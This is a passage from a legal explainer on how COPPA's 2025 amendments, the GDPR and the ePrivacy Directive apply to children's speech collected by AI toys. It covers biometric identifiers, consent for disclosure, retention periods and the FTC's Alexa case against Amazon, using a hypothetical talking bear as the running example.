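Industry groups and some other commenters objected that the phrase could cover data that identifies nobody. For example, a reading app might record only how well a child pronounces "th". Other commenters mentioned speech apps for autistic children and the motion sensors in connected toys. kidSAFE asked whether the text transcript of a child's conversation with a toy would count as derived data. Several also saw a conflict with the audio file exception, because an operator has to derive data from a child's voice to answer the child.

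The FTC dropped the phrase, agreeing that it might include data that cannot currently be used to identify and contact a specific person. The agency said it had meant to cover templates made from a body feature, and it listed voiceprints, facial templates, faceprints and gait patterns instead. An ordinary transcript is not such a template, so it is very unlikely to be a biometric identifier, but what the child says in it may still be personal information.

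The FTC refused to narrow the definition further, so it covers an identifier that "can be used" for automated or semi-automated recognition of an individual. Industry groups wanted "is used", partly because several state laws cover biometric data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. They argued that a company should not need consent for a capability it never uses. The FTC answered that a name or telephone number is personal information regardless of what a company does with it. It also said a test based on actual use would encourage companies to store sensitive data for later and would be harder to enforce.

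The FTC also rejected an exception for biometric data that a company deletes promptly. Companies had asked for one so that they could use faces or fingerprints for security and age checks. State attorneys general replied that thieves can steal data even if a company holds it only briefly. A company therefore still needs parental consent for a voiceprint that it deletes within seconds.

COPPA may not require parental consent for a template that never leaves the toy, because the law covers information collected online. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies, noted in its comments on the rule that the FTC had previously accepted that processing data only on a device does not trigger COPPA. On that view, if Miko keeps certain face and wake-word data on the robot as promised, this affects the company's legal duties as well as the data's security.

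#### The numbers inside a speech model

Speech software converts each short stretch of audio into a list of numbers, then uses those numbers to predict words or, in newer systems, a spoken reply. The lists can reflect the speaker's pitch and accent as well as the words. A voiceprint is also a list of numbers, but its makers design it to be similar whenever the same person speaks and different for everyone else.

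If someone could compare such a model's internal numbers from two conversations and reliably tell that the same child was speaking, the numbers could arguably count as a biometric identifier under the "can be used" test, even if the company uses them only for transcription. The lack of an exception for prompt deletion strengthens this argument.

There are also good arguments that a speech recogniser's internal numbers are not all biometric identifiers. The FTC removed "data derived from voice data" to exclude derived data that cannot identify an individual. A good recogniser may discard much of what distinguishes one speaker from another, because it has to recognise the same word whoever says it. Most of its internal numbers also disappear within moments, and no one can look up a child with them without saving them and building a system to compare them. If they all counted as biometric identifiers,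 an operator using a modern speech recogniser could almost never use the audio file exception, which requires that it collect "no other personal information".

Given that last argument, the FTC is unlikely to treat the temporary numbers inside an ordinary recogniser as voiceprints. But if the bear's maker saved the numbers to give the toy a memory of how the girl sounds, an engineer could test whether they match her later recordings and distinguish her from other children. A high success rate would be strong evidence that the numbers "can be used" to recognise her. The rule sets no accuracy threshold, so it is unclear how high the rate would have to be.

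### Separate consent for disclosure

COPPA has long allowed parents to let a company collect their child's information but not share it with third parties. The 2025 amendments also require the company to get separate consent for the sharing, unless it is "integral" to the service. The girl's mother could therefore allow the bear to record her daughter but refuse to let its maker pass the conversations to an advertiser.

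Supporters said that parents often had to accept tracking or their child could not play. Opponents replied that the old rule already gave parents the right to allow play without tracking, and that more requests would lead tired parents to click through without reading. Some wanted the FTC to accept an unticked box in the existing consent form.

The FTC kept the separate consent requirement but let operators ask for consent either during setup or later, when the child tries to use a feature that shares data. The parent must take a distinct action to agree, and a misleading or manipulative design makes the consent invalid. An operator may not exclude a child because the parent refuses. The FTC deleted a sentence saying this from its proposal because it considered such exclusion already forbidden.

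A disclosure is integral if it is necessary to provide the product or service the customer is asking for. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, gave the example of a video game platform that must send some player data to another company so that that company's virtual world can load. The FTC declined to list integral disclosures because whether a disclosure is integral depends on the service. It did say that disclosures for payment or other benefits, for advertising, and for training or developing AI are not integral.

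### Does sending speech to a model provider need separate consent?

If the model provider uses the girl's words only to compose the bear's answer, the bear's maker probably does not need separate parental consent. Two arguments support this conclusion, and the choice between them affects the maker's other duties.

The company would first argue that the provider supports the bear's "internal operations". Under COPPA, a company that does only this work and uses the information for nothing else is not a third party, and giving it the information is not a disclosure. Internal operations include activities necessary to maintain or analyse the functioning of a service, personalise its content or protect its security. A talking bear cannot function without something to produce its replies, and the FTC has interpreted the list fairly broadly, to include product improvement and fraud prevention, for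 example.

Another item on the list supports the opposite reading. It covers fulfilling a child's request, but only under two older exceptions, which let an operator use contact details such as an email address to reply to a child. The FTC did not add the audio file exception to this item when it created that exception in 2025. Someone could argue that the omission was deliberate, and that answering a child's spoken question is therefore not "support". This item would also have little purpose if almost anything a product needs counted as maintaining its functioning.

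The broader reading of "support" is more practical, because few toy makers could build their own speech recogniser and language model. It also fits the rule's definition of an operator, which allows for service providers collecting information on an operator's behalf. But the text is unclear, so a cautious company would prepare for the narrower reading.

Under that reading, the model provider is a third party, but the disclosure is still integral because the mother bought a talking bear, and it cannot talk unless the model receives what her daughter said. The company would not need separate consent for the disclosure, but it would have to identify the provider in its notices.

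The choice between the two readings affects whether the bear's maker can use text plus and the audio file exception. Text plus and the exception both forbid disclosure, even when it is integral to the service. If the model provider is a third party, the maker must use one of the seven stronger consent methods, and it cannot rely on the audio file exception when it sends the provider a recording. The table shows the likely results.

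| | Provider only supports internal operations | Provider is a third party but only produces answers | Provider also trains its own models on the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate consent for disclosure | No | No, because it is integral | Yes, for the training |
| Text plus or email plus | Allowed if the operator discloses nothing else | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Audio file exception for a recording sent to the provider | Possible if the operator meets every other condition | Not available | Not available |
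| Provider in the direct notice | Not required as a third party | By name or category | By name or category |

The provider's contract with the toy company is important because a company supports internal operations only if it does not use or disclose the information "for any other purpose". Agreements like the ones Curio describes, in which vendors promise not to share data, could help to show that a provider meets this condition, but they would also have to restrict the vendor's own use of the data. Monitoring for abuse is a borderline case. A provider that scans the girl's conversation to stop the bear from giving harmful replies is protecting the toy's users. If it keeps the same conversation to improve safety filters for all its customers, it may be using it for its own purpose.

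Whichever reading applies, the bear's maker must take reasonable steps to establish that another company can protect a child's information before releasing it to that company, and must get written assurances that the company will do so.

AI toy makers may also change models often, as newer or cheaper ones appear. An operator needs fresh consent for a material change in its practices. The FTC said it was unlikely to regard adding a new third party as a material change if the operator had already disclosed that category of third party. The bear's maker could therefore probably switch language model companies without asking the mother again. It would need her consent if the new provider wanted to do anything with the conversations that the original notice had not described.

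## How long may recordings and transcripts be kept under COPPA, and how is that enforced?

COPPA requires an operator to delete a child's recordings and transcripts once it no longer needs them for the purposes it disclosed to parents, even if a parent consented to their collection. The 2025 amendments expressly forbid keeping them indefinitely. The rule sets no maximum number of days, so each operator chooses and publishes its own retention period. The FTC can challenge how long a company keeps children's data, as it did with Amazon in 2023.

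### Purpose, business need and deletion time

Section 312.10 of the COPPA Rule requires companies to keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary. In 2019, some commenters told the FTC that companies could read the section as permission to keep data forever because it contained no time limit. The FTC answered that the rule already prohibited indefinite retention, and it has now added that prohibition to the text.

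The amended section also requires a written retention policy that gives the purposes for which the operator collects children's information, the business need for keeping it, and a timeframe for deleting it. The operator must publish the policy in its online notice. An operator with a general retention policy does not need a separate one for children if the general policy covers these points.

The FTC estimated that writing the retention policy would take an operator about ten hours. The IAB, a trade group for online advertising, thought this too low and asked the agency to accept general descriptions of purposes and timeframes. The FTC declined, noting that the IAB had offered no evidence about the burden. Other commenters objected that publishing the policies could reveal trade secrets or weaken security. The FTC was not persuaded. It expected publication to help families choose products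 and to help ensure that operators obey the rest of the rule.

Publishing the retention policy should also make the limit easier to enforce. An outsider can't easily judge whether a toy company needs a transcript for 60 days. But if the bear's maker promises to delete transcripts after 30 days and a leak exposes conversations from last year, the FTC can also accuse the company of deceiving parents.

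Commenters disagreed most about which purposes justify keeping data. The FTC had proposed to forbid retention for any "secondary purpose", and the IAB asked whether that would include improving a product or personalising its content. The FTC replied that an operator may keep data for several purposes, including those two, if it discloses each purpose, the business need for keeping the data and when it will be deleted. It then dropped the phrase "secondary purpose" because it had caused confusion.

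The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, wanted a stricter test that would have let operators keep data only as long as necessary and proportionate "to provide the service requested by a child or parent". The FTC thought the rule already gave enough protection because it also forbids operators from collecting more data than a child's activity reasonably requires.

The two tests could give different results for the talking bear. Under the stricter one, its maker could keep the girl's question about the sky for a few seconds to answer it, or for some weeks if the product lets her mother read the log. Under the FTC's test, the maker can add "improving speech recognition for children" to its purposes and keep the question longer, if it can justify the extra time. The mother has to consent to that purpose, but few parents will return the toy because of one line in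 its retention policy.

Many companies asked to keep some data indefinitely, for example to prevent fraud, maintain financial records or comply with other laws. Epic Games wanted to preserve players' scores, purchases and messages. kidSAFE asked for an exception for products that parents buy with a lifetime subscription, and a few commenters wanted one for data that a parent or child tells the company to keep.

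The FTC granted none of these exceptions, but it said that operators could set a reasonable period for each purpose and start it from an event. For instance, an operator may keep information for a specific time after the child last uses the service or the subscription ends, if it has a business need and explains this in its policy. Counting from the end of the subscription doesn't suit a lifetime subscription, which may never end, so a company that sold the bear on those terms would do better to count from the last time anyone used it.

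### What the bear's policy might say

The table sketches a policy for the imaginary bear. The periods are illustrations, not numbers from the rule.

| What the maker keeps | Purpose and business need | When it deletes the data |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | To transcribe the question so that the bear can answer | As soon as the bear has answered |
| Transcript and conversation log | To let a parent read what the child and the bear said | 30 days after the conversation |
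| The child's name, interests and other remembered facts | To greet the child and return to earlier topics | Six months after anyone last used the bear |
| Conversations that a safety filter flags | To investigate and correct harmful answers | 90 days after the flag |
| Internet addresses in server logs | To detect faults and break-ins | 30 days after the connection |

The retention period for recordings is the easiest to justify, because the audio isn't needed once the bear has answered. The period for transcripts is more debatable. A mother who checks the app every weekend needs a few weeks of conversations, not several years. Curio's 90 days could also be lawful, since the company cites quality and safety, but a longer period would need a better explanation.

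This policy is weakest on the facts that the bear stores about the girl. If she gets the bear at four and plays with it until she is ten, the six months don't start until she stops, so the company accumulates six years of information about her. The FTC's example allows a company to count from the last use, but each fact must still be reasonably necessary for its purpose. The company has little need to keep a record of a kindergarten quarrel when the girl is nine. A careful company would also delete any fact that the bear had not used for a few months.

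The retention policy must match what the company's suppliers do. If the model provider keeps prompts for 60 days to look for abuse, the bear's maker can't truthfully tell parents that all transcripts are deleted after 30. A promise to keep data "as long as necessary to provide and improve our services" wouldn't be enough either, because it gives two purposes but no time limit.

### Parents' rights and the duty of security

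Under § 312.6, a parent can have a child's data deleted before these periods end. The parent can also ask what the operator has collected from the child, review it and refuse further collection. The operator must make sure that the person asking is the parent, or a stranger could obtain the girl's conversations by requesting them. If the parent refuses further collection or has the data deleted, the operator may stop providing the service, so the mother may lose the bear's talking feature if she has the log deleted.

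When a parent asks for deletion or the retention period ends, a business has to delete every copy of the child's data. The FTC tells businesses to include back-ups and separate databases. This is difficult for AI toy companies, because what a child says to the toy could be in the parent's app, an error report, a back-up and the model provider's records.

Section 312.8 requires a company to protect the data while it holds them. Since the 2025 amendments, an operator has needed a written security programme suited to its size and to the sensitivity of the information. It must put at least one employee in charge, assess the risks at least once a year, and adopt and test safeguards against them. The FTC allows a single programme for the whole business and lets the responsible employee have other duties, so a ten-person toy company doesn't have to hire a security officer. Consumer Reports pointed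 out in its comments that short retention also helps with security because it leaves less data to steal.

Compliance programmes approved by the FTC, such as kidSAFE's, must assess their member companies at least once a year. The 2025 amendments made clear that these assessments must cover security as well as privacy. kidSAFE objected that this was beyond its competence and would force programmes to raise fees significantly. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which also runs a programme, feared that programmes would have to become "data security system auditors". CARU, a third programme, welcomed the change and said it had reviewed members' security for over 20 years. The FTC kept the requirement and expected reviews of small companies to cost less. But companies do not have to join a programme, and those that don't may have no outside reviewer until a regulator investigates them.

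### The case against Amazon

In May 2019, a coalition of advocacy groups complained to the FTC that Amazon was keeping children's personal information from the Echo Dot Kids Edition for too long. The FTC sent Amazon its first formal demand for information that July. In 2023, the Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf. The allegations that follow come from the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). Amazon settled without admitting or denying them.

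Alexa saved children's recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default. Amazon linked them to a profile containing the child's name, birth date and gender, and kept them even when the child had not used the profile for years. In September 2019, two months after the FTC's demand, Amazon began to offer automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, but indefinite storage remained the default.

Amazon gave three reasons for keeping the recordings: to respond to children's commands, to let parents review them, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government replied that Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to respond to a child, and that neither of the other purposes required keeping recordings forever. It also saw a commercial motive, since children speak differently from adults and their recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand them.

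The government did not say how long Amazon could have kept recordings for parents to review or for improving Alexa, so the case gives the bear's maker little help in choosing between 30 days and two years. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, ruled out only the extreme, saying in the FTC's announcement that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever "for any reason".

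Amazon also failed to delete everything parents asked it to. Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript in other databases, where it could still use the text to improve its products. Parents had no way to notice, because selecting "delete recording" removed both the play button and the written text from the screen.

Amazon also kept copies of location data from the Alexa app after users had asked it to delete the data. It discovered the problem in February 2018 and wrongly marked it as fixed that October. It was still finding new deletion errors in early 2022.

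Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees could access Alexa users' recordings, and about 15,000 of them had no business need to. Many did not work on Alexa products. The government argued that keeping recordings unlawfully had exposed users to this needless access. Its COPPA claims were that Amazon had kept children's recordings too long, failed to delete transcripts when parents asked, and not told parents the truth about deletion. It did not accuse Amazon of breaking COPPA's security rule.

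Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach to COPPA with the FTC before it launched the children's service on Alexa. It also said it kept recordings until parents deleted them, and that parents could choose a shorter period or no storage.

Under this defence, a parent's power to delete recordings substitutes for a time limit. The FTC regards deletion at a parent's request and the limit on retention as separate duties, so a company must delete data that have served their purpose even if no parent asks. The FTC's view fits the rule better, because the two duties are in different sections and the limit does not depend on what a parent does. Amazon's approach also required parents to know about the recordings and remember to delete them.

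### The penalty and the court order

Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and accept the terms in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). The federal court then entered the order, as the Justice Department announced in *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Under its main terms for voice data, Amazon must:

- identify child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the child's personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again;
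- delete recordings and transcripts when a user asks, and any personal information that Alexa collected from a child when a parent asks;
- not use the deleted information to create or improve products, although it may keep using products it made earlier;
- tell the public why it keeps voice data and how to have them deleted;
- not mislead users about how it stores or deletes voice data, or who can see them;
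- have a vice president certify its compliance every year for ten years.

The order sets no retention period for profiles in use. If a girl spoke to Alexa once a year, her profile would remain active, and the 18-month inactivity rule would never require Amazon to delete what she said at five. The order also requires a 20-year privacy programme for location data only, with staff training, access controls and annual tests.

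Amazon's $25 million penalty comes to at most about $31 for each of the more than 800,000 child profiles, and it also settled claims about adults' data. The government put Amazon's annual revenue at over $380 billion, so the company took in $25 million about every 35 minutes. The money alone was unlikely to change how Amazon behaves. The duty to find and delete old profiles probably had more effect, because Amazon would face a court if it failed.

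The Amazon order lets parents keep an inactive profile, which may conflict with the amended rule. Tessa Gorman, the acting US attorney in Seattle, said that some parents might be delighted to have the recordings for sentimental reasons. But in 2025 the FTC declined to make an exception for data that parents want a company to keep, and it ruled out permanent storage. Amazon could perhaps keep the data for a fixed number of years at a parent's request. Parents who want to keep recordings permanently would be safer saving their own copies, since COPPA doesn't restrict what parents keep.

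### What Alexa keeps now

Amazon now removes children's profiles after 18 months without activity, unless parents opt out. Parents can also have recordings and transcripts deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months. If they choose not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the audio once it has processed the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the conversation's last exchange. Amazon tells parents about these transcripts, but it didn't tell them about the ones it kept before mid-2019.

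All of these shorter periods apply only if a parent changes a setting. Amazon said in 2023 that it kept recordings until parents deleted them, and it still describes automatic deletion as optional. If a family has never opened the settings and the child still uses Alexa, Amazon therefore probably has every recording of the child.

It is doubtful whether that satisfies the amended rule. Amazon's *Children's Privacy Disclosure* is dated 22 April 2026, the deadline for complying with most of the amendments. In its paragraph on retention, Amazon says it will keep children's information as long as its purposes require, as the law permits or requires, "or as otherwise communicated to you", but gives no number of days or months. Amazon could argue that it communicates the periods through Alexa's settings and its deletion of inactive profiles. But an optional period sets no deletion time for parents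 who don't choose one, and the paragraph closely resembles the general statement that the IAB asked the FTC to accept.

Choosing not to save recordings can also interfere with parental controls. Alexa can recognise a child by a voiceprint, which Amazon calls a voice ID, and switch to its children's service when she speaks. If her parents choose not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the household's voice IDs, and a shared speaker might then give her the adult version of Alexa, without her parental controls. Her parents can avoid this by turning on the children's service for the whole device, but then everyone who uses the speaker gets it.

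Deleting data takes more effort on a child's device than on some others. With the older version of Alexa, an adult can enable a setting and then say, "Delete what I just said." According to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, this does not work on a device in children's mode, so parents need the app or another Alexa device on the account. The restriction makes some sense because a child could otherwise erase a conversation before her parents heard it.

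Deleting recordings and transcripts does not delete everything Amazon learned from them. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the company may keep notes that users asked Alexa to remember, their preferences, and records of what Alexa did for them. It also keeps a copy of the transcript when someone reports a problem with an answer. To remove all of a child's information, parents can ask customer service to delete everything Amazon collected through the children's service. The court order requires Amazon to carry out that request.

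Amazon may process a child's voice for certain Alexa features without a parent's consent, but it says it does not store the recording. The audio file exception allows this kind of use.

### Enforcement since the Alexa case

In September 2025, the FTC announced a case against Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable robot toys. The agency alleged that Apitor's Android app contained another company's software, which collected children's precise locations without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay. Although the case concerned location data rather than speech, a toy maker could face a similar claim if it added a speech-recognition service that handled children's recordings carelessly, because the FTC pursued Apitor over software that someone else had written. The suspended penalty also shows that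 a fine may achieve little against a small manufacturer.

Penalties against large companies have grown. In August 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement with TikTok, its parent company ByteDance and affiliated companies over compliance with COPPA. Of that, $300 million was due immediately and the rest when a court entered an order. In September, a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree between TikTok and the FTC, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

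In September 2025, the FTC also ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they use and share personal information from conversations, how they enforce their age limits, and what they do to reduce harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The answers could give the agency detailed evidence of what chatbot companies do with children's conversations after answering them. It lacked that evidence when it wrote the retention rule.

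## What legal basis does the GDPR require for processing a child's speech?

Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR, so a company does not always need a parent's consent to process a child's speech. The maker of a talking bear may be able to rely on another basis, such as a contract, to answer a child's question. It will usually need consent to do anything more with the child's voice, such as using the recording to improve its software or teaching the bear to recognise the child.

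### When a parent has to consent

The GDPR's six legal bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests. Legitimate interests allow a company to use personal data for its own or someone else's benefit unless the person's interests outweigh that benefit, which is more likely when the person is a child. A toy company needs a basis for each purpose for which it uses the data, and will mostly have to choose between consent, contract and legitimate interests.

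The company's choice of legal basis affects what a parent can do later to stop the processing. If the company relies on consent, the parent can withdraw it at any time. If it relies on legitimate interests, the parent can object, but the company may continue if it shows compelling reasons. If it relies on a contract, the parent may have to give up the product to stop the processing.

Article 8's rule on parental consent applies only when a company relies on consent for an online service that it offers "directly to a child", as quoted in Eduverse's *Children's consent*. If the child is under the age limit, someone with parental responsibility must give or authorise the consent.

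Article 8 applies only when a company relies on consent. A company that relies on a contract or on legitimate interests does not have to meet it, though it must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* describes Article 8 too broadly, as requiring parental authorisation for processing the data of children under the age limit, whatever the legal basis.

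### The age limit in different countries

Children can consent for themselves from age 16 unless their country sets a lower limit, which can't be below 13. *Digital Age of Consent under the GDPR*, a guide by the compliance firm GDPRLocal, lists ten jurisdictions in the EU and UK that kept 16, nine that chose 13, and the rest at 14 or 15. Germany and Ireland use 16, Austria 14 and the UK 13. France chose 15, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A seven-year-old is below every limit, so the differences matter only for children aged 13 to 15. In London, a 14-year-old can consent to an app that stores her conversations, but in Berlin she would need a parent's consent.

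The UK has made its age limit easier to change. Section 72 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets a minister set any age from 13 to 16 by regulations. The regulations can apply to particular kinds of service, so a minister could perhaps raise the age only for chatbots. In July 2026 the government decided not to raise the age for now, according to IAB UK's *Government confirms further online safety measures for young people*. IAB UK, a trade body for online advertising, had argued against an increase.

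Laws that set a minimum age for social media limit who may use a platform, but they do not set the age at which a child can consent to the use of her data. The UK government announced in DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026) that children under 16 will not be able to hold social media accounts from 26 May 2027. It expects the ban to cover platforms including TikTok and Instagram. Interface's *Social Media Age Gating in the EU* (2026) surveys similar laws that some EU countries have passed or proposed.

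### Consent to reach into the device

The ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners, also applies to the bear as a device. Article 5(3) requires consent before a company stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there. The exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for whatever is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested.

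The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, applied both laws to voice software in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). It defines a voice assistant as software that can hold a spoken dialogue in natural language, and notes that companies put some assistants in devices for children. The bear therefore falls within the guidelines, although the EDPB wrote them before generative AI toys came on sale. The guidelines are not law, but the regulators who enforce the GDPR wrote them. They do not bind the UK's regulator, because the UK had already left the EU.

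The EDPB considers that the ePrivacy rule applies because a voice device holds the user's speech, if only briefly, and the company's servers then access it. Answering the girl's question falls within the exception for a service the user requested. The company needs consent under the directive for any other purpose.

Industry groups objected to this during the public consultation. One was the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth that receives funding from the firm and more than 80 member companies. Its *Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2021) pointed out that the draft treated assistants as "terminal equipment", the directive's term for a user's device, even though an assistant is software. It also argued that a company does not gain access to a device when the user chooses to send speech to a server, just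 as a search engine does not when someone types a query.

The EDPB accepted the first point and rewrote the paragraph to describe assistants as software that always operates through a physical device, which is the terminal equipment, but it did not change its conclusion. CIPL's comparison with a search engine is reasonable for the girl's words, since she starts the transmission. It is weaker for a device number or settings stored in the bear, which she does not choose to send.

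The ePrivacy rule also affects the choice of basis under the GDPR. Since a company needs consent under the directive for extra purposes, the EDPB considers consent generally the most suitable GDPR basis for them too. CIPL objected that the GDPR does not rank its six bases, and that the directive covers only storing data on the device and accessing it there, not what a company does with the data afterwards. CIPL is right that there is no ranking, but the EDPB kept its text, in which "generally" allows for exceptions. A toy maker would gain little from using a different GDPR basis if it still had to ask a parent for consent under the directive.

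Consent is also difficult when several children share a toy. The EDPB expects companies to link each consent to a specific user, and to process unregistered users' speech only to carry out their requests. CIPL wanted one consent for the whole device. It warned that companies might otherwise have to collect more sensitive data to identify every speaker by voice.

The bear's maker would face this problem if the mother agreed to let it use her daughter's recordings to improve speech recognition, and a friend then came to play. Without voiceprints, the company could not tell which recordings were the friend's. It could let the mother pause this use in her app, but she would have to remember to do it. It would be safer to use only recordings that a parent selects and submits for this purpose.

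Accidental recordings are even harder to justify legally. The EDPB thinks it highly unlikely that either ePrivacy exception covers them or that a mistaken activation counts as consent. A company that discovers such a recording must delete it unless the company has a valid legal basis for each use.

### Which basis fits each purpose?

The EDPB distinguishes four common purposes for processing speech. The table applies the EDPB's views to the bear. It splits profiling into two rows because the EDPB treats advertising more strictly than personalised content.

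| Purpose | What the bear's maker might do | Basis the EDPB accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out requests | Transcribe "why is the sky blue?" and speak an answer | Contract, or possibly consent if the product needs no account |
| Improving the system | Send a misheard question to a human reviewer | Not contract; in practice, consent |
| Recognising the speaker | Tell the girl from her brother by voice | Explicit consent |
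| Profiling for personalised content | Steer later conversations towards dinosaurs | Contract if this is a necessary part of the service requested; otherwise consent |
| Profiling for advertising | Promote another company's dinosaur toys | Consent in every case |

When a user makes a request, the contract covers every step from capturing the speech to producing the spoken reply, including exchanges with outside knowledge sources. The language model in the bear serves much the same purpose as those sources.

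The EDPB stresses that accepting a contract is not the same as giving consent under the GDPR. When a mother taps "I agree" on the terms of service, she makes a contract with the company. The company cannot later treat that tap as her consent to have people listen to her daughter. It must offer a separate choice for each purpose that needs consent.

Industry objected strongly to the EDPB's position that a company's contract with a user does not require it to use that user's recordings to improve its voice assistant. The EDPB reasons that an assistant already works when the customer takes it out of the box, and that people sign up for an existing service rather than a future one. In its example of processing that the contract does not require, a user has to repeat a command three times, and the company sends the recordings to human reviewers and adds the corrected versions to its training data.

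CIPL answered that a voice service must keep learning in order to work. In 2019, the little-known musician Lil Nas X became one of the most requested artists, and assistants had to learn the many ways customers pronounced his name. Studying false activations also helps companies prevent them. CIPL wanted companies to be able to rely on a contract or legitimate interests for such work, but the EDPB left its paragraph unchanged.

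Children's speech is a good example for CIPL's argument, because a talking bear that misunderstands seven-year-olds does not provide the service their parents bought. But the maker could improve the bear with recordings from families who volunteered, so it would struggle to show that it must keep a particular girl's voice recordings to perform the contract for her bear. The EDPB does accept a contract as the basis for machine learning that the service needs to function. Whether legitimate interests could justify training a generative model on children's conversations is a wider dispute.

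Whether personalisation counts as part of the service depends on the product. The EDPB considers the nature of the service, what an average user expects, how the company promotes it, and whether it could work without personalisation. Curio's advertising of toys that learn from a child would support a claim that memory is part of the product. On the other hand, a toy bear can explain the sky to a girl without knowing that she likes dinosaurs, which suggests that the toy could work without personalisation.

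Awkwardly, this test lets a company strengthen its legal position by advertising how much its toy remembers. But the test has limits. The EDPB regards uses such as analysing a speaker's feelings as far beyond what people reasonably expect from a voice assistant. A maker that recorded the girl's mood without telling her mother could hardly claim that the mother had requested it.

### When a voice becomes biometric data

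Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the processing of sensitive data, called special categories, unless an exception applies. These include biometric data that a company processes "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". A recording of the girl's question meets that test if software compares her voice with a stored voiceprint to find out who is speaking, but not if the bear's maker only transcribes it.

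The EDPB caused confusion by writing that "voice data is inherently biometric personal data". CIPL objected that a voicemail is no more biometric than a photograph, because the GDPR's definition requires specific technical processing of a person's features. CIPL's reading is better, and a footnote in the guidelines supports it by applying the GDPR's reasoning about photographs to voices. The EDPB kept the sentence, but it makes little practical difference because the EDPB requires an Article 9 exception for voice data only when a company uses the voice to identify someone or when the data are sensitive for another reason.

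Whether Article 9 applies therefore depends on the company's purpose, the approach the FTC rejected for COPPA. If the bear's maker saved numbers from its speech model to help with transcription, Article 9 probably would not apply until the maker used them to recognise the girl, even if COPPA already covered them. Article 9 also would not cover an estimate from software that only judges whether a speaker is a child, because that does not identify anyone. The company would still need a legal basis for the estimate.

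The EDPB considers explicit consent the only suitable exception for voice recognition. For consent to be freely given, a company must also offer another way to identify the user. For instance, the bear's app could show a button for each child. The EDPB recommends that companies create, store and match voiceprints only on the device, and that they start recognition only when a user asks for it.

The EDPB warns that an assistant which analyses every voice to find a registered user also processes the voices of people, such as visitors, who never agreed. CIPL called this inaccurate because the software only checks whether a voice matches a stored profile and cannot identify a stranger, but the EDPB did not change its position. Checking for a match still requires the software to measure a visitor's voice, even if it never learns the visitor's name.

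A child's words can also be special-category data, which under the GDPR includes information about health and religious beliefs. A girl who tells her toy bear about her asthma or her family's prayers reveals such information. The EDPB's examples are narrower, such as medical appointments in a calendar or a third-party app that tracks ovulation, where the company can predict what it will receive. The maker of a toy that chats about anything cannot know in advance which parts of a conversation will be sensitive, but if it stores the conversations, it will probably need explicit consent for those parts.

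### A toy that the parent buys and the child uses

Neither the GDPR nor the guidelines explain whether a company offers a toy "directly to a child" when a parent buys it. The bear's maker seems to do so, because it designed the bear for children, and the girl talks to the bear and hears the answers herself. The maker could argue that it deals with the mother, who pays, opens the account and accepts the terms. But the EDPB appears to consider such offers direct, because it applies Article 8 to voice assistants without mentioning the condition, and advises companies that rely on consent to get permission from parents or guardians.

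Whether Article 8 applies matters less for a seven-year-old than for a mature 15-year-old in Germany. Consent must be informed, and a seven-year-old cannot understand what a company may do with a conversation log, so an adult would have to decide for her even without Article 8. The 15-year-old might be able to consent for herself if Article 8 did not apply. The company's specific duty to verify the parent also comes from Article 8, so it applies only if the article does.

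It is less clear whether the mother's contract lets the company avoid Article 8. The EDPB accepts a contract with the registered user as the basis for carrying out requests. It adds that national contract law sets the conditions for relying on a contract to process children's data, which implies that a company can sometimes rely on one.

Relying on a contract is difficult because Article 6 requires "a contract to which the data subject is party". The data subject (the person the data is about) is the girl, and she has not agreed to anything. The maker would need to show that her mother made the contract on her behalf, or that the girl is a party in some other way. Countries differ on when a young child can be bound by a contract, and Article 8 does not change those rules. The EDPB does not discuss children who use a product through a parent's account, although this is normal for toys.

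The maker could instead rely on legitimate interests. A company can defend few uses of a child's data more easily than answering a question she has just asked, if it does nothing else with the data. According to Baker McKenzie, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make it easier to rely on this basis when developing and operating AI systems, though companies would still have to consider whether the person is a child.

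The maker can therefore probably answer the girl without relying on consent, whichever of the two bases applies. It is less clear whether it can also keep a log for her mother to read without relying on consent. The mother may have bought the bear partly for that feature, but her daughter did not ask for it and may not want it.

### Checking that a parent is consenting

When Article 8 applies, a company must make "reasonable efforts" to verify that someone with parental responsibility has consented, taking available technology into account. The GDPR has no equivalent of COPPA's list of nine methods for doing this. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises that a company may need to verify ages to meet this duty, and reports that the Irish and UK regulators want checks that are effective and proportionate to a service's risks. At the time the firm wrote, the UK regulator had issued two fines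 related to parental consent in 2026.

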